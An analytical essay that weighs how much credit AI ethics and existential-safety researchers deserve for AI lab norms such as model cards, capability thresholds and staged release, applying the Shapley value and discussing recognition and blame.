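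But ethics researchers also wanted their work to affect decisions. The internal audit that Deborah Raji and her colleagues designed ended with a decision on whether to launch the product. Three years before any company had a capability threshold, Google's reviewers turned down credit-scoring work because of concerns about discrimination. Google DeepMind's review council, which assessed Gemini against Google's AI Principles, set targets for areas such as child safety. Existential-safety researchers can therefore claim credit for advance promises tied to what a model can do, which is a narrower achievement than getting companies to act on test results.

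### The credit is joint

The Gemini report also shows how thoroughly companies have mixed the two traditions. Its expanded version includes a model card for the largest Gemini model, tests for stereotypes, and the finding that the models did worse on images from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe. It also covers weapons and self-replication. Google asked outside testers to examine self-replication and representational harms. Its contracts required suppliers to pay data workers at least a local living wage.

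Those who think the credit is joint can argue that each community's contribution would have been worth much less without the other's. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has respected a threshold unless it publishes its results, but the company may publish them and do nothing if it hasn't promised to act. If the value comes from the combination, there may be no fact about whether one community contributed 40% or 60% of it.

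A result from Roytburg and Miller gives this view some support. In their analysis, 83.1% of links between co-authors stayed within one community, compared with 71.2% of links between papers that shared an author, so the literature is less divided than the researchers. Neither figure measures mixing inside companies, which seems to have gone further.

The argument for joint credit rightly values the combination of the two groups' work, but it goes too far if it means that their contributions can't be told apart. OpenAI acknowledged that the format of its GPT-4 system card came from one set of researchers and the test of autonomous replication from another. Calling the credit joint can also be a polite way to avoid asking what either group would have achieved alone.

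### Other people made the difference

Researchers propose far more practices than companies adopt, so one view is that the real causes of lab norms are whatever made companies choose some proposals and ignore the rest. Datasheets and model cards came from overlapping teams, but only model cards became routine, partly because a datasheet could expose a company to lawsuits. One person interviewed for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* said that companies focus on toxic content because it fits their existing models of corporate risk, whereas bias is less obvious to them.

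Governments also influenced which risks companies examined. Google chose outside testers with expertise in areas that included those listed in the White House commitments, an American executive order and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at Britain's AI summit in 2023. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Fortune complained that the company had apparently broken its promises to governments. Google's employees, rather than either community of researchers, pressured the company into making its promise on weapons.

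Many of the ideas were also old. Researchers from both communities had largely imported them from electronics, food labelling, biosafety and computer security.

Importing an idea still takes work, and pressure from customers or governments does not determine how a company will respond. A legislator who wants AI companies to be more open needs something specific to require. California's legislators could let developers satisfy the law with a "system card or model card" because such documents already existed. This fourth answer explains well why some proposals succeeded and others failed, but it explains less well where the successful ones got their content.

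### What the records can settle

The five tests of credit give different results for different practices. In the table, each mark shows how good the evidence is, and the words after it give the answer the evidence supports.

| Test | Documentation | Project review | Capability thresholds | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | **Documented:** ethics researchers, borrowing from electronics and food labels | **Unknown:** DeepMind's founders agreed secret terms by 2014, and other professions had reviewed projects for decades | **Documented:** the team now called METR, in 2023 | **Documented:** OpenAI in 2019, after a 2018 report that borrowed from computer security |
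| Transmission | **Documented:** OpenAI cited the model card paper | **Plausible:** the founder of Google's fairness-testing team helped to write its principles | **Documented:** Anthropic credited METR's team | **Documented:** three of the report's authors worked on the GPT-2 announcement |
| Adoption | **Documented:** routine, though many cards are almost empty | **Documented:** Google, Microsoft and IBM all had it by 2021 | **Documented:** 16 companies promised frameworks in 2024 | **Documented:** Hugging Face and the Allen Institute followed OpenAI |
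| Survival under pressure | **Documented:** the format survived, but few cards give results for separate groups | **Documented:** Google kept reviewing projects but dropped its weapons ban | **Documented:** OpenAI paused some work, but Anthropic gave up its promise to pause | **Plausible:** Anthropic restricted Mythos for safety, but restrictions can also suit a business |
| What would have happened otherwise | **Plausible:** some kind of record, with less about fairness | **Plausible:** review within a year or two, with fewer questions about bias | **Unknown:** governments might have asked for something similar | **Plausible:** restricted access for commercial reasons, with less public explanation |

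The bottom row is guesswork, because nobody can observe how the past decade would have gone without one of the communities. The guess is most reliable for documentation, since five groups proposed something similar within a year and IBM had its own commercial reasons. It is least reliable for capability thresholds, where very few people outside existential safety were working on the idea before Anthropic adopted it.

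### Why the rule of division matters

Suppose a practice would be worth 40 points if only ethics researchers had worked on it, 30 if only existential-safety researchers had, and 100 if both had. A natural way to divide the credit is to give each group the value that would be lost without it. Without the ethics researchers, the value would fall from 100 to 30, so they would get 70 points. Without the existential-safety researchers, it would fall to 40, so they would get 60. The credit would then add up to 130 points for a practice worth 100.

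The same rule can also give out too little credit. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, uses the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently at about the same time. If either had never lived, the world would still have had calculus, so the rule gives neither any credit.

Sempere prefers the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, notes how much each adds on arrival, and takes the average over every possible order. With two contributors there are only two orders:

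| Order of arrival | Ethics researchers add | Existential-safety researchers add |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics researchers first | 40 | 60 |
| Existential-safety researchers first | 70 | 30 |
| Average | 55 | 45 |

These shares add up to 100, and Newton and Leibniz would each get half the credit for calculus. In the invented example, ethics researchers get slightly more credit than existential-safety researchers.

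Now suppose that existential-safety researchers alone would have reached 80 points instead of 30. Ethics researchers would still add 40 if they came first, but only 20 if they came second, so their share falls to the average, 30, and the other group's share rises to 70. In both versions, the two groups did the same work and produced a practice worth 100. Existential-safety researchers now get more of the credit only because of a different guess about what they would have achieved without ethics researchers. In general, each extra point that one group could have achieved alone moves half a point of credit to it from the other.

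Companies might also have achieved something without either community. If they would have reached 20 points by themselves, the original shares of 55 and 45 both fall by 10, and the remaining 20 points belong to neither group. This example illustrates the argument for crediting employees, regulators and older professions. How much companies would have achieved without either community therefore matters more than any dispute about dates, but it is unknown and can't be determined from the bottom row of the table.

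The answer also depends on who counts as one contributor. If a documentation practice worth 60 points needed one company to adopt it and any one of five research groups to design it, the Shapley value would give the company 50 points and each group 2, because the groups could have replaced one another. If the five groups counted as a single community, they would get 30 points instead of a combined 10. The grouping also mattered in Sempere's invented vaccination campaign, where a charity's share fell from 250,000 people to about 45,000 when the government counted as ten agencies instead of one. Asking how much "ethics researchers" contributed already involves such a choice, because it treats them as one group.

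The Shapley value ignores who actually came first, which Sempere expects to be its most controversial feature. If credit in the original example depended on order of arrival and ethics researchers had come first, they would get 40 points and the later group 60. Sempere ignores the order because people could otherwise gain credit by waiting for others to commit. This rule is sensible for donors deciding when to give, but it is less obviously fair to researchers who took a risk on an unpopular subject before anyone else would.

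The essay *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably" the correct way to think about dividing credit. The arithmetic is sound, and it stops two groups from each claiming full credit for a shared success. But "indisputably" is too strong for the history of lab norms, because the calculation requires an estimate of what each group would have achieved alone, and people who already favour one community will tend to choose an estimate that suits it.

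### Who has received recognition?

Researchers credit one another mostly through citations. In *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) observed that recent Google publications discussed model cards without citing the paper that introduced them. Two of that paper's authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had left Google in bitter disputes, so the omission could look like an attempt to forget them.

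Widder's only example is Google's first Gemini report, and he was right about the version he cited. A copy of *Gemini* from 6 December 2023 mentions model cards with no citation. But EEDesignIt's *Google's Gemini is Not in the Cards* quotes a copy with two question marks after "model cards", which typesetting software for scientific papers often prints when a reference is broken. By 19 December, Google had added a citation of Mitchell and colleagues' paper to the same sentence. The omission was probably a mistake that Google corrected within two weeks, so it is weak evidence of a wider habit. OpenAI had cited the paper earlier that year.

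Widder makes a better point about what Google chose to publicise. Google has a prominent web page about model cards, but he could not find a similar one about *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper at the centre of Gebru's departure. A company gains from publicising research that makes it look responsible and has little reason to publicise criticism of its main products, even when the same people wrote both.

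Existential-safety researchers have also missed out on recognition. California's legislators, for example, credited the major AI companies, rather than METR, with safety frameworks. In both cases, the organisation that adopted an idea became better known for it than the people who proposed it.

The employees who carry out a norm receive even less recognition. Widder interviewed 75 people who work with technology, mostly in industry, between 2021 and 2023. When he asked what they considered a chore, they most often named the paperwork for releasing a new system, which often included a model card. One engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the release procedure for one product, and her colleagues left it to her every time after that. Only 13 of the 75 were women, and Widder did not measure how often this happens. A company that treats the work as a chore will probably do it badly,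 which may help explain why so many model cards contain little detail.

### Three meanings of credit

These complaints are about recognition, which people earn by having an idea or doing the work, even if somebody else would have done the same a month later. Leibniz is a great mathematician even if the world would have had calculus without him. By this standard, the inventors of the model card and METR's team both have strong claims, and the documents are good enough to establish them.

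Causal responsibility depends on how different the world would be without someone. A person or group can deserve a lot of recognition but have little causal responsibility, which is probably true of each of the five documentation groups. Conversely, Hugging Face did little that was intellectually new when it built model cards into its website, but it may have done more to spread them than any later paper.

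A foundation also needs to know what its next grant would change, and past success is only a rough guide to this. Even if existential-safety researchers deserve most of the credit for dangerous-capability evaluations, another grant might add little, because companies and several governments now have their own reasons to pay for these tests. Bias testing may have a weaker record of changing companies' decisions but more room for improvement. Google reported that its Gemini models quickly reached accuracy scores close to 99% on most of the bias datasets it used, and that the field needed new ways to measure stereotypes. A few good researchers might make a large difference there.

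Funders can also go wrong by counting only what would be lost without them. Sempere imagines twenty people who can either join a project worth 100 points that needs all of them, or each do something worth 10 points alone. Since the project would fail without any one of them, each can claim all 100 points, which makes joining look ten times better than working alone. But if they all join, they produce 100 points instead of 200. The Shapley value divides the credit among them, so each would get only 5 points for joining and would rightly prefer to work alone. When several funders of AI research have paid for parts of the same system card, each may be similarly tempted to report the whole card as its own success.

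Still, a funder that knows what the others will do can compare the results of its own options without dividing up any credit. If the other nineteen people are certain to join the project, the twentieth should join too, since the choice is between 100 points and 10. The Shapley value is more useful for judging a past record than for deciding the next grant.

Even a good estimate of an average grant's effect may mislead. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) criticises the assumption that benefits grow smoothly with the size of an effort. Norms and laws often don't fit that assumption. A campaign to make companies publish error rates for different groups may achieve nothing for years and then succeed completely when a legislature passes a bill. The last grant before the vote would look very effective and the earlier ones useless, though the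 bill might have needed all of them.

### Blame for empty and harmful norms

Anyone who accepts credit for a norm should expect some of the blame for its failures. If ethics researchers count every model card on Hugging Face as evidence of their influence, they have to count the tens of thousands with blank risk sections too, though the developers who left those sections blank deserve most of the blame.

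Widder argues that model cards are worse than empty, because companies that accept numbers as the proper way to discuss ethics become less willing to listen to people who speak from experience. One engineer told him that much of a model card was "subjective", since a colleague might answer the same questions differently, and that his team was trying to automate it. A woman of colour who worked on virtual reality asked her company to offer a choice of skin colours for users' virtual hands and a way to use the product with one hand. The company replied that nobody had asked for this, and made the hands grey.

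The engineer's story supports Widder's argument better than the virtual-reality case does. In the virtual-reality case, the woman had first cited research on diversity and pointed out that her proposal would attract customers. Those arguments failed too, so her employer seems to have ignored every kind of evidence. Widder himself calls *Gender Shades* and model cards extremely important, and face-analysis companies probably would not have paid as much attention to complaints without error rates. Some of the engineers he interviewed want to reduce ethics to a calculation, but the interviews do not show that model cards caused this.

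Existential-safety researchers deserve more blame for secrecy than AI ethics researchers do, because their arguments helped OpenAI justify withholding basic facts about GPT-4. They contributed only a little to that decision, since OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold the same facts, but some of them worked at the company.

Sempere gives an example that closely fits the AI founders' defence that somebody else would have built the same systems. Ten people each copy GPT-2 and release it, and one release is enough to do all the damage. Each of them can truthfully say that the damage would have happened without them, so a rule that blames people only for what would not have happened without them blames nobody. The Shapley value gives each of them a tenth of the blame. A founder who prefers the more forgiving rule has to apply it to good deeds too, and give up credit for any safety practice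 that a competitor would have introduced anyway.
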